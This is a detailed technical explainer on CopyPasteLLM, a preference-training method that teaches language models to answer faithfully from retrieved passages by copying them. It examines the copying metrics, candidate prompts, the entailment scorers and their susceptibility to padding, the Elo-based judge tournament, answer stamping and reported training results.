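*Copy coverage*, $\kappa$, is the share of the answer's tokens that belong to a copied fragment. *Copy density*, $\delta$, is the average length of the fragment that each token belongs to, counting uncopied tokens as zero. Each fragment adds its squared length to the total being averaged, so long fragments get more weight.

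An answer of ten tokens with copied spans of six and two tokens has a coverage of $(6+2)/10=0.8$ and a density of $(36+4)/10=4.0$. If the same eight tokens came in four spans of two, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would fall to $(4+4+4+4)/10=1.6$. Density has no fixed maximum, since a verbatim answer of ten tokens has a density of 10 and one of a hundred tokens has a density of 100. Comparing densities between answers of very different lengths is therefore risky.

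Single matching words count as fragments, even "the" and "of", so ordinary paraphrase scores well above zero. Llama-3-8B had a median coverage of 0.552 and a median density of 2.70 when it reasoned step by step under an instruction to base its answer strictly on the context. A coverage of 0.55 is therefore roughly what a model produces without being asked to copy.

Neither coverage nor density measures meaning. Suppose a museum's leaflet says "The museum is closed on Tuesdays and open on Mondays", and a model answers "The museum is closed on Mondays". Every word of the answer is in the leaflet, in fragments of five words and one, so coverage is 1.0 and density is 4.3, yet the answer contradicts the leaflet. Grusky and colleagues noted that coverage has this weakness, since borrowed words in a new order can convey something the source never stated. Density falls when the words are thoroughly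 shuffled, but it stays high here because only the last word of the answer breaks a long copied phrase.

### Six answers to one question

The table uses an invented example to show how Long and colleagues obtain each candidate. The leaflet reads, "From March the museum is closed on Tuesdays. Tickets bought for a Tuesday remain valid for a month." The question is which day the museum is closed.

| Candidate | How the model produces it | What it might look like |
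|---|---|---|
| Base | It sees the question and no context | "The museum is closed on Mondays." |
| Attributed | It sees the context and an instruction to base the answer strictly on it | "According to the leaflet, you can't visit on Tuesdays." |
| Citations | It sees numbered passages and must cite them after each sentence they support | "It now shuts every Tuesday", followed by the number of the passage |
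| CP-Order | It picks relevant sentences and puts them in order | Both sentences of the leaflet, unchanged |
| CP-Link | It picks sentences and writes short transitions between them | Both sentences, joined by "For those who have already booked:" |
| CP-Refine | It writes an answer that copies heavily, then revises it | "The museum is closed on Tuesdays from March." |

Long and colleagues class the first three as abstractive. The word fits Base only loosely, since the model has no passage to rephrase. It answers from parametric knowledge, much as the model in SSFO does when it answers without the passage.

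CP-Order is the strictest of the extractive methods. The instructions tell the model to copy every complete sentence that could help answer the question, without changing or merging any, and to include a sentence when in doubt. A program then compares each sentence with the source and keeps only those with a similarity of at least 0.95. The model receives the remaining sentences with identifying numbers and returns only the numbers, in the order that reads best. Because it writes no sentences of its own, it can't add anything from memory, but the answer may read like a set of separate quotations.

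CP-Link is meant to repair this by having the model write a transition of at most 15 words between neighbouring sentences. The model may also add an introduction and a conclusion. Long and colleagues intend the transitions to add no new facts, but the prompt doesn't include that restriction. It calls for logical connections and lists progression, contrast, addition and conclusion as common types, which could lead a model to assert that one sentence contrasts with another, or follows from it, when the source contains no such claim.

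DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, generates the candidate answers used in CopyPasteLLM's training data. The models that Long and colleagues train have seven or eight billion parameters, so the method, like Context-DPO, depends on a much stronger model. As in SSFO, though, a single model generates both answers in every pair.

### The refinement loop

CP-Refine works by revision, with one prompt for a writer and another for a reviewer:

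1. The writer drafts an answer from the question and the context. Its instructions are to reuse relevant text, preserve exact wording, add only essential connections, use no outside facts and keep the English natural.
2. The reviewer reads the draft together with its current copying score and makes up to three suggestions. These can concern copying, facts that aren't in the context, or whether the draft answers the question.
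3. If the copying score is at least 0.99, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the writer revises the draft in the light of the suggestions, for at most five rounds.

The copying score combines coverage and density:

$$\sigma=0.6\,\kappa+\min\!\left(\frac{\delta^{0.25}}{4},\;0.4\right)$$

Coverage can contribute at most 0.6 and density at most 0.4, so the maximum score is 1. The fourth root flattens the effect of density, whose contribution reaches its cap at a density of $1.6^4\approx6.6$ and does not increase with longer quotations after that.

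The 0.99 threshold is very demanding. Even an answer that earns the full 0.4 from density needs $0.6\,\kappa\ge0.59$, so its coverage must be at least 98.3%, which allows at most one new token in every sixty. An answer with no new tokens still needs a density of about 5.9 to pass.

| Answer | Coverage | Density | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B's typical paraphrase | 0.552 | 2.7 | 0.65 |
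| Ten tokens, four copied spans of two | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.76 |
| Ten tokens, copied spans of six and two | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.83 |
| "The museum is closed on Mondays" | 1.00 | 4.3 | 0.96 |
| Sixty tokens, one of them new, in long spans | 0.983 | 6.6 or more | 0.99 |

Long and colleagues describe CP-Refine as a soft constraint, in contrast to the hard constraints of CP-Order and CP-Link. A limit of one new token in sixty is hardly soft. What is soft is the freedom to cut sentences up and rejoin the pieces, and the fact that a draft which never reaches 0.99 still becomes a candidate after the last round. (The published pseudocode joins the two stopping conditions with "or" where "and" must be meant. Read literally, it would keep revising a draft until the score passed, however many rounds that took.)

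Revision stops based on the score alone. A draft that quotes the wrong paragraph word for word passes in the first round, so although the reviewer may note that it doesn't answer the question, the writer has no chance to revise it. Relevance therefore depends on the writer's judgement and on later filtering.

### How the candidates scored

Before training anything, Long and colleagues compared the three extractive prompts with Attributed and Citations. They used four models and three question sets: RAGTruth, the counterfactual part of FaithEval, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The table shows faithfulness, then perplexity, each averaged over the three sets. Faithfulness is the average of AlignScore and MiniCheck, both *entailment scorers* (small trained models that rate how far a text supports a claim). Perplexity measures how unpredictable the answer is to GPT-2, an older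 language model. It is a rough measure of fluency, and lower is better.

| Candidate | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed | 77.6 / 26.8 | 70.7 / 134.8 | 72.5 / 115.6 | 71.9 / 42.6 |
| Citations | 60.5 / 18.8 | 77.4 / 25.2 | 81.6 / 25.4 | 74.6 / 31.3 |
| CP-Order | 87.7 / 47.3 | 91.4 / 29.2 | 91.7 / 34.7 | 91.0 / 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 / 52.8 | 82.0 / 20.5 | 86.8 / 33.5 | 80.5 / 32.8 |
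| CP-Refine | 87.3 / 21.0 | 88.7 / 21.1 | 90.5 / 22.7 | 88.9 / 26.1 |

All three extractive prompts produce more faithful answers than the two abstractive ones overall, though CP-Link only narrowly beats or roughly matches Citations on some individual datasets. With DeepSeek-V3, the model that matters for the training data, CP-Order scores 19 points higher on faithfulness than Attributed. CP-Refine scores two points lower than CP-Order, but its text is much more predictable under GPT-2. CP-Refine's answers are also the most relevant of the three extractive methods, measured by how close the answer's embedding (a numerical representation of its meaning) is to the question's. CP-Link's transitions make answers more relevant than CP-Order's only when DeepSeek-V3 writes them.

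Llama-3.1-8B's average perplexity of 134.8 for Attributed answers is high mainly because of FaithEval. Its perplexities on the other two datasets are 26.2 and 47.4, which implies about 331 on FaithEval, probably because the model gave very short answers there and GPT-2 had little text to predict from. On RAGTruth, DeepSeek-V3's answers have a perplexity of 27.5 for Attributed, 59.1 for CP-Order and 22.6 for CP-Refine. The high CP-Order figure is expected, since sentences copied from several web pages read badly when placed side by side.

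These results are better evidence for copying than the original correlation, because the same model answers the same questions under each prompt. They still don't isolate the effect of copying. CP-Refine's reviewer also tells the writer to remove facts that aren't in the context, and the writer gets several attempts, whereas an Attributed answer is a single draft. Long and colleagues don't report the obvious control, an Attributed answer with the same reviewer and no copying requirement.

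The faithfulness scores are also imperfect. Scorers of this kind tend to score copied text higher, yet on RAGTruth, MiniCheck gives DeepSeek-V3's CP-Order answers only 75.5 out of 100, although they consist of sentences from the passages. AlignScore gives the same answers 92.9. Either MiniCheck misses word-for-word support, or some sentences lose their meaning when taken out of the surrounding text.

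### Does copying make an answer faithful?

*FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries by asking questions about them, reports that factual errors were more frequent in summary sentences whose wording was further from the source's. If so, a method could improve its faithfulness score just by copying more, without getting better at paraphrasing.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) built a control for this. They sorted a summarisation dataset's training examples into four groups by the coverage of their reference summaries, then trained a separate model on each group, with no special mechanism for faithfulness. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the most abstractive model had a coverage of 50.3% and people judged 71.8% of its output faithful. For the most extractive model, the figures were 86.9% and 89.2%. A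 line through the four models shows how much faithfulness to expect at each level of copying, and a method improves what they call *effective faithfulness* only if it lies above that line.

The next table shows the results of the test on Gigaword. The last column gives the control value, interpolated linearly between the two nearest of the four models. Loss truncation drops training examples with unusually high loss, and DAE trains only on the summary words that an automatic checker marks as supported.

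| System | Coverage, % | Judged faithful, % | Control at that coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

On Gigaword, loss truncation and DAE both improved on ordinary training and copied more, but neither reached the control. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE did slightly better than the control. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but the Gigaword results don't quite support this. Judging by the control line, the extra copying accounts for about 0.6 points of loss truncation's 3.8-point gain, and the ordinary model started well below that line. A safer conclusion is that neither method did better on Gigaword than simply training on more extractive examples.

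Their selector shows that the trade-off isn't fixed. It takes one summary from each of the four models and picks the most abstractive one that a trained classifier accepts as faithful. The resulting summaries copied less than those from ordinary training and were slightly more faithful. When human judgements replaced the classifier, faithfulness rose to 98.0% at a coverage of only 63.6%. The candidates therefore usually included a faithful summary with fairly little copying, but it was hard to identify.

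Long and colleagues intend their answers to copy more, so the extra copying is not a failure of their method. Ladhak and colleagues accept that anyone who wants only faithfulness can build a more extractive system. The finding matters more for what a model learns from the pairs. An Attributed answer may be a faithful paraphrase, but using it as the rejected answer still trains the model away from paraphrasing. The model can therefore learn to quote the context without learning to trust it, and only tests that don't reward quotation can reveal the difference.

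Even copied text can misrepresent its source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from news articles. One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave their trash behind, which is why an Indian army team plans to collect it. One system kept the sentence about failing climbers, dropped the one about trash, and continued with "That's why", so its summary implies that the team is going because most climbers fail. Another system placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which wrongly implies that they died cleaning up trash.

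30.3% of the summaries had at least one problem. Most of these problems were words that depended on missing text, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to (15.4% of summaries) or a "but" with nothing before it (10.7%). These can confuse a reader without stating anything false. Pronouns referred to the wrong thing in 3.9% of summaries, and 1.1% had false connections, so at most about 5% had one of the two errors that make a text say something its source doesn't. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate of about 30% for abstractive summaries of the same kind of article. The gap is probably narrower with current models, but copying still seems safer on the whole.

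The systems in that study kept sentences in their original order. CP-Order runs a greater risk of such errors because it rearranges sentences and, on RAGTruth, draws them from three separate passages. Long and colleagues' results hint at this problem. They had a judge model compare pairs of answers for altered information and for false links between unrelated parts of the context, then converted its verdicts into ratings. On RAGTruth with Mistral-7B, the judge rated CP-Order slightly worse than Attributed on both kinds of error, even though MiniCheck scored CP-Order far higher, at 91.3 against 69.6.

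CP-Link did worse, with the lowest rating of the five methods for false links on all three datasets with both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3. With DeepSeek-V3, its ratings were between 1351 and 1375, compared with 1565 to 1652 for CP-Refine. CP-Link copies the same kind of sentences that CP-Order uses, so the transitions are the likely cause.

Automatic checks are bad at catching these errors. Zhang and colleagues compared four faithfulness measures designed for abstractive summaries with their human labels, and the highest correlation was only 0.37. The two entailment-based measures, FactCC and DAE, had correlations of 0.11 and 0.05. They check one sentence or grammatical link at a time, and each sentence in an extractive answer is accurate on its own.

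## How do entailment scores and judge models turn candidates into preference pairs?

Given six candidate answers to a question, Long and colleagues automatically discard the bad ones, pick the one to prefer, and decide which of the others to train against. Trained scorers filter the candidates, a judge model ranks those that remain, and a program adds a right or wrong final answer to some of them.

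According to the leaflet in the invented museum example from earlier, the museum is closed on Tuesdays from March, and tickets bought for a Tuesday remain valid for a month.

### The filters

Long and colleagues remove any candidate that misses even one of six thresholds: two for faithfulness (AlignScore and MiniCheck), two for copying (coverage and density), one for relevance to the question and one for fluency. They don't report the threshold values.

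AlignScore rates an answer as a whole. It splits long texts into pieces, rates each piece and combines the ratings into one number. The model is fairly small, with 355 million parameters, and was trained on 4.7 million examples from many tasks.

MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) takes a document and a single sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 normally counts as support. If there are several documents, one supporting document is enough. MiniCheck has no separate verdict for contradiction. If a document says the museum is open every day and doesn't mention a café, "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "The museum has a café" would both count as unsupported.

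Checking even one sentence can be hard. In an example from the paper, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the weather excuse and objects only to the labour one. The summary is mostly right, and a checker has to combine two speakers' remarks to find the error.

Tang, Laban and Durrett therefore built training examples that require combining sentences in this way. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only when taken together, then a document containing all of these sentences. For instance, it might write in one sentence that a museum is closed the day after the weekly market, and in another that the market is on Mondays. Leaving out either sentence produces a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. They made further examples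 by deleting sentences from real documents, and added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, to their 14,000 synthetic ones.

They tested the result on ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | All ten datasets | Long-form answers (LFQA) | Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) |
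|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 84.5 | 58.3 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | 85.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 | 83.1 | 59.2 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4, and running it on the whole test cost about 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4. But its 74.7% accuracy is fairly low for a filter. If the errors split evenly, it would discard about a quarter of the supported sentences and let through about a quarter of the unsupported ones. All three checkers were only a little better than chance on the experts' questions. Requiring a candidate to pass both AlignScore and MiniCheck should let fewer unsupported answers through, but it will also discard more good ones.

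The faithfulness filters are most useful for keeping unfaithful answers from becoming the chosen answer in a pair. An unfaithful answer that gets past them does little harm as the rejected answer, since that answer is meant to be unfaithful.

The copying filters can't do that job, as the museum candidates show. The figures below count words and ignore punctuation and capitals.

| Candidate | Coverage | Density | Does the leaflet support it? |
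|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The museum is closed on Mondays" | 0.83 | 4.2 | No |
| Attributed: "According to the leaflet, you can't visit on Tuesdays" | 0.33 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Citations: "It now shuts every Tuesday" | 0.20 | 0.2 | Yes |
| CP-Order: both sentences | 1.00 | 18.0 | Yes |
| CP-Link: both sentences and a transition | 0.79 | 6.9 | Yes |
| CP-Refine: "The museum is closed on Tuesdays from March" | 1.00 | 5.0 | Yes |

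A minimum coverage of 0.5 would keep the false answer and drop both correct paraphrases. The relevance filter (embedding similarity) is also unlikely to remove the false answer, because that answer is plainly about the museum's closing day, and the fluency filter (perplexity) is unlikely to remove it either. Only AlignScore and MiniCheck are designed to detect that the day is wrong.

### Do entailment scorers reward copying?

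The scorers can give a summary a higher score for including text copied from the source, even if its errors remain. This matters especially for extractive answers. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended random source sentences to summaries with known errors. AlignScore and MiniCheck both scored the longer summaries higher. For most of the scorers tested, the increase was often at least as large as the increase from correcting the error.

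Averaging explains part of this. If a score averages over sentences, a single false sentence scores 0, but the same sentence followed by three copied from the context scores 0.75. That average correctly reflects that most of the text is supported, but a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would let the false sentence through. CP-Order's answers err on the side of including sentences, so they probably get some of this benefit. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would remove it.

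Ramprasad and Wallace also found that appending filler such as "The document discusses" can raise scores. Averaging over genuine content can't explain this, because the filler adds no information. MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. With a similar phrase, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's British release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Ramprasad and Wallace picked these examples for effect, but the average increase for the vulnerable scorers was still 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction produced.

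They also tested how far the scorers depend on surface features such as word overlap. They trained a small classifier on those features alone and labelled a summary "hard" if the classifier was confident and wrong. Every scorer did worse on the hard summaries. Some of that drop may come from mistakes in the human labels, since a mislabelled summary is also likely to be labelled hard. AlignScore and MiniCheck held up better than older methods on summaries of medium difficulty, so they use more than overlap, but they still seem to rely on it.

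The scorers' bias and CopyPasteLLM therefore both favour copying. A copied answer may pass where an equally faithful paraphrase fails, so an extractive candidate's high AlignScore is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks.

A prompted language model might make a better filter. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, the filler hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, also preferred a prompted model. To check whether short claims extracted from chatbot answers followed from their source sentences, they labelled 80 such claims themselves. An entailment model's results differed from their labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while prompted GPT-4o's differed on 5.

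The difference between 32 and 12 shows how much an entailment model's verdicts can depend on its set-up. The difference between 12 and 5 is modest for a sample of 80. The entailment model dates from 2020 and was neither AlignScore nor MiniCheck. It came from the team behind ANLI, and training on ANLI alone seems a poor preparation for this task. When Tang, Laban and Durrett trained MiniCheck's base model on the full ANLI dataset without their synthetic examples, its balanced accuracy was 61.4%, compared with MiniCheck's 74.7%. Metropolitansky and Larson's result is therefore not an error rate for the scorers Long and colleagues used. The better reason to consider a prompted model is its resistance to padding.

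### The tournament

Long and colleagues do use a prompted model for the next step. The judge is Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. It sees the context and two unlabelled answers and replies "A", "B" or "TIE". It makes two kinds of comparison, each with its own definition of an error:

- **Twist** means altering key information in the context, such as a number, a date, a subject or a conclusion. "The museum is closed on Mondays" is a twist.
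- **Causal** means forcing a link between unrelated parts of the context to reach a conclusion that the context doesn't support. "The museum is closed on Tuesdays because tickets remain valid for a month" would be an example.

An Elo system, the kind of rating that chess players have, converts the verdicts into a ranking. Each candidate has a rating $R$, and the gap between two ratings gives the result that the system expects:

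$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},\qquad R_A'=R_A+K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

$S_A$ is the actual result for candidate A: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The formula for $E_A$ is the Bradley–Terry model again. $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating. Long and colleagues don't give their $K$ or their starting rating, but their published ratings average 1500 for each dataset and error type, so the starting rating was presumably 1500.

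Suppose $K=32$, a common choice, and CP-Refine, with 1560 points, is compared with CP-Link, with 1440. The 120-point gap gives CP-Refine an expected result of 0.666.

| Verdict | Change for CP-Refine | New rating, CP-Refine | New rating, CP-Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Refine wins | +10.7 | 1570.7 | 1429.3 |
| Tie | −5.3 | 1554.7 | 1445.3 |
| CP-Link wins | −21.3 | 1538.7 | 1461.3 |

An unexpected result moves the ratings more than an expected one. This is useful when players meet only some of their rivals, but six candidates make only 15 pairings, and if the judge compares them all, counting wins would work nearly as well. The judge is asked which answer has *fewer* errors of a given kind, and the training pairs record only which candidate came first, so a candidate that lost narrowly becomes a rejected answer just like the one that came last. Long and colleagues' claim that the final preference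 reflects the severity of the errors therefore seems too strong.

The judge's prompt also omits the question, so an answer that accurately quotes an irrelevant paragraph loses no points. Long and colleagues describe a third kind of error, fabrication, meaning statements with no basis in the context, but they list no instruction for it. For example, a claim that the museum has a café neither alters a fact in the leaflet nor links two of them, so it is left to AlignScore and MiniCheck to detect. This is a notable gap because such additions were common in RAGTruth.

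### Can the judge set its own knowledge aside?

The prompt tells the judge to assume that the context is "absolutely correct" and not to question it. Most of the training questions come from FaithEval, whose passages support false answers. A judge that relied on its own knowledge might prefer the true answers to these questions, which is the same error the training is supposed to remove.

Ramprasad and Wallace measured this fault in GPT-4o-mini by asking it to score how well summaries agreed with their articles, which were based on Wikipedia and either accurate or altered. With accurate articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With altered articles, where the unsupported summary was the true one, that rose to 3.1%, and the gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries narrowed.

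An error rate of 3% is still low, and it probably matters little in this tournament, because a true but unfaithful answer would have to beat all the others. If only extractive candidates can become the chosen answer, according to Long and colleagues' main text, it could never be chosen. The judge's harder task is choosing between extractive candidates, where the errors are misleading connections between accurate sentences. Long and colleagues report no check of the judge's verdicts against people's. Such a check seems worth making, because in Kochelka and colleagues' 2026 comparison, one judge model agreed with people about twice as closely as another on the same outputs.

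### Answer stamping

An extractive answer may quote the right sentences without ever stating a conclusion. Long and colleagues deal with this by *answer stamping*. When a dataset comes with correct and incorrect answers, a program appends the correct one, called the gold answer, to the winning candidate. It appends a wrong answer to each of the other extractive candidates and leaves the abstractive ones as they are. If CP-Refine wins the museum tournament, the result looks like this:

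| Candidate | Role | Stamp | How it differs from the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Refine | Chosen | "Tuesday" | |
| CP-Order | Rejected | "Monday" | Wrong ending |
| CP-Link | Rejected | "Monday" | Wrong ending, added transition |
| Attributed | Rejected | None | Less copying, no stamp |
| Citations | Rejected | None | Less copying, no stamp |
| Base | Rejected | None | Wrong day, no stamp |

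The stamped CP-Order answer contradicts itself by quoting the leaflet's statement that the museum closes on Tuesdays and then concluding "Monday". Training against such answers is sensible because a model can read a passage correctly and still fall back on its prior beliefs when it chooses an answer. These pairs teach it to match its conclusion to the evidence it has just quoted.

In FaithEval, the gold answer is the false one that the passage supports. For the question about why a tree branch floats, the chosen answer quotes the passage on magnetised wood and ends by naming magnetism. If the rejected answer is buoyancy, the true option, the pair trains the model against its own knowledge, much as Context-DPO does. If it is another false option that the model never believed, the pair mainly rewards careful reading.

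None of these pairs isolates the effect of copying. When the rejected answer is extractive, both answers copy heavily and the clearest difference is the ending. When it is abstractive, the chosen answer copies more, but it is also the only one that ends with an explicit answer. A model could therefore make progress on all the abstractive pairs just by learning to finish with a stated answer or to avoid paraphrase. A cleaner test of copying would append the gold answer to both sides of every pair. The appended answers do matter, since accuracy falls sharply without them.

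Long and colleagues also give two different rules for picking the winning (gold) answer. In their main text and conference slides, it is the best extractive candidate. Their formal algorithm instead picks the best of all the candidates that passed the filters, which could be a paraphrase.

The choice of rule could affect many pairs. In the earlier comparison of prompts on FaithEval, where DeepSeek-V3 wrote the answers, the judge's verdicts on false links gave Attributed an Elo rating of 1535, against 1548 for CP-Order and 1565 for CP-Refine. With these ratings, Attributed's expected score is about 48% against CP-Order and 46% against CP-Refine. If the rule lets paraphrases win, they will probably win quite often, and the pairs will then teach much less about copying.

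When a paraphrase wins, the algorithm puts every abstractive candidate on the rejected side, including the winner. The same answer would then be chosen with a stamp and rejected without it. This odd result suggests that the main text describes what Long and colleagues actually did.

### How many pairs are there?

The 365 training samples are questions with their contexts, not preference pairs. Of these, 241 come from FaithEval, 108 from PubMedQA and 16 from RAGTruth. RAGTruth has no gold answers, so its 16 questions get no stamps, and the winner becomes the chosen answer while all the others are rejected.

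One chosen answer and five rejected ones make at most five pairs per question, or 1,825 in total. The training log gives a similar figure. In their ablation tests, Long and colleagues report 218 training steps over two passes through the data, which makes 109 steps per pass. Each step used 16 pairs if they trained on a single graphics processor (2 at a time, accumulated over 8 rounds). That gives about $109\times16=1{,}744$ pairs, or 4.8 per question. (They refer to "365 preference pairs" in describing these tests, but 365 pairs would have taken only 23 steps per pass.)

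Long and colleagues describe their training data as fifty times smaller than Context-DPO's, comparing 365 questions with 18,000. Counted in pairs, it is closer to ten times smaller. That still greatly reduces training, but each of the 365 questions also needed six candidates from a very large model, some of which were revised several times.

Judging by the number of pairs, the filters seem to have removed only about 80 of the 2,190 candidates for these questions, since there would be 1,825 pairs if all six candidates for every question had passed. But any meaningful faithfulness threshold should have removed most of the Base answers to FaithEval questions, and any meaningful copying threshold should have removed many paraphrases. Either the thresholds were very loose or, more likely, the filtering mainly decided which *questions* to keep.

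If so, the filtering was highly selective, and more so for some datasets than others. The training set contains 24% of the available FaithEval questions, 11% of the PubMedQA questions and 2% of the RAGTruth ones. The extractive prompts also copied most on FaithEval and least on RAGTruth, and MiniCheck's scores for DeepSeek-V3's extractive answers followed the same order. The filters may therefore have favoured questions that a few quoted sentences can answer. Almost none of RAGTruth's everyday questions, which often require combining several web pages, remained. As a result, two-thirds of the training questions have a false passage and a false gold answer.

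### Scoring answers against the truth

*Ext2Gen* (Song, Choi and Kim, 2025) uses a very different filter to build pairs for a related purpose: training a model to find the one useful passage among as many as 25 irrelevant ones. The model first copies the relevant sentences from the retrieved passages and then writes an answer.

They first filtered the questions. GPT-4o had written many of the questions and answers, so they used a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, to check that the useful passage contained the answer and that the irrelevant ones did not. About 18,000 of 20,000 questions remained. Eight models, with 3 billion to 405 billion parameters, then answered each one.

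Four measures compare each answer with the known correct answer. Two check whether the response contains the correct answer, one automatically (accuracy) and one with a judge model. The other two measure similarity: ROUGE-L compares the wording, and BERTScore the meaning. Song and colleagues tried two rules for making pairs:

1. **Inclusion only.** Each response gets one point for each inclusion check it passes. A response with at least one point can be chosen over any response with fewer. This produced 120,000 pairs.
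2. **Inclusion, then similarity.** The same pairs, plus pairs of responses that tie on inclusion but whose combined similarity scores differ by more than 0.30. This produced 150,000 pairs.

None of the four measures uses the context, or even the sentences that the model copied out. A response can therefore be chosen even if the model extracted irrelevant sentences and answered correctly from parametric knowledge. This may not matter much with real passages, which are usually accurate, but the resulting pairs give the model no particular reason to trust a passage that contradicts its memory. Long and colleagues' counterfactual passages do give it one, because the model can get the gold answer only from the passage or by a lucky guess.

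Using eight models produces answers that vary widely in quality, but it also means that whether an answer was chosen is correlated with which model wrote it. Under the second rule, the smallest model supplied 7.9% of the chosen responses and 22.7% of the rejected ones, while the largest supplied 16.9% of the chosen and 5.6% of the rejected. The trained model could therefore lower its loss partly by imitating the larger models' style. CopyPasteLLM's pairs avoid this particular shortcut because DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the candidates.

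The pairing rule clearly affected the trained models, as the table shows for Llama-3.1-8B. Precision measures how accurately the model selects sentences from the relevant passage, and recall measures how much of the relevant material it covers.

| Measure | Untrained | Inclusion only | Inclusion, then similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.341 | 0.481 | 0.463 |
| Judge model | 0.733 | 0.889 | 0.860 |
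| ROUGE-L | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.370 |
| BERTScore | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.885 |
| Average of the four | 0.536 | 0.610 | 0.644 |
| Words per answer | 46 | 59 | 43 |
| Precision of extracted sentences | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Recall of extracted sentences | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Rewarding inclusion alone produced longer answers, which makes sense because a longer answer has more chances to contain the right words. Song and colleagues consider the second rule better because of its higher average. But that average is taken over the same four measures that selected the training pairs, so training on the second rule gives a model an advantage on ROUGE-L that training on the first does not. ROUGE-L accounts for the whole lead, and without it the averages are 0.743 for inclusion only and 0.736 for the second rule.

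The extraction results are more convincing because neither rule scored the extracted sentences. The second rule raised precision from 0.43 to 0.62 and slightly improved recall, so choosing concise, correct answers seems to have also taught the model to quote more selectively.

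## Does the training work, and does it beat the alternatives?

Training on copied answers makes small models much more likely to answer from a passage that contradicts their prior beliefs, and their answers from true passages improve too. It is less clear whether the training works better than the alternatives, because its lead varies widely between tests.

Long and colleagues trained CopyPasteLLM from three instruction-tuned models: Mistral-7B-v0.2, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V3 had written all the answers in the preference pairs. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

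$$W'=W+\tfrac{128}{64}\,BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share an inner dimension of 64. For Llama-3-8B, they contain about 168 million trainable parameters, or 2% of the model. Training used the standard DPO loss with $\beta=0.3$ and made two passes through the pairs (one for Llama-3.1).

### What the training achieved

Long and colleagues measured the models' *accuracy* and *hit rate*. For accuracy, they gave the model the passage, the question and a list of options, and required it to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. ConFiQA doesn't include options, so they supplied the passage's answer, the true answer and "unknown". For hit rate, they had the model reason step by step in free text and counted a response as a hit if it contained the expected answer.

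The table gives accuracy on false passages. "Prompted" is the untrained model with an instruction to base its answer strictly on the context.

| Model | FaithEval | ConFiQA, single-hop | ConFiQA, multi-hop | ConFiQA, multi-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 67.1 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 92.8 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 65.6 | 56.6 | 29.2 | 39.0 |
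| Mistral-7B, trained | 89.3 | 84.4 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 65.5 | 49.9 | 39.8 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 92.6 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 |

These gains are far too large to be chance. The hit rates rise much less. On single-hop ConFiQA questions, the prompted Llama-3-8B already mentioned the passage's answer 91.4% of the time when it could reason in free text, and training raised that to 96.7%. On FaithEval, the hit rate rose only from 34.2% to 37.2%, although that test is harsh because responses must reproduce long phrases exactly. The hit rate rose a lot only on the multi-conflict questions, from 53.6% to 75.9%. Much of the training's effect is therefore on which answer the model commits to when it has to pick one immediately.

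With true passages, average accuracy across the three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. Most of the gain came from multi-hop and multi-conflict questions, especially from Mistral-7B, which went from 71.2% to 91.9% on the multi-hop set. Llama-3-8B had little room to improve on biomedical questions from PubMedQA and went from 97.3% to 97.5%. The familiar option was correct in these tests, and the trained models picked it more often than before. This rules out the possibility that their scores on false passages came from learning to pick whichever option sounds less familiar.

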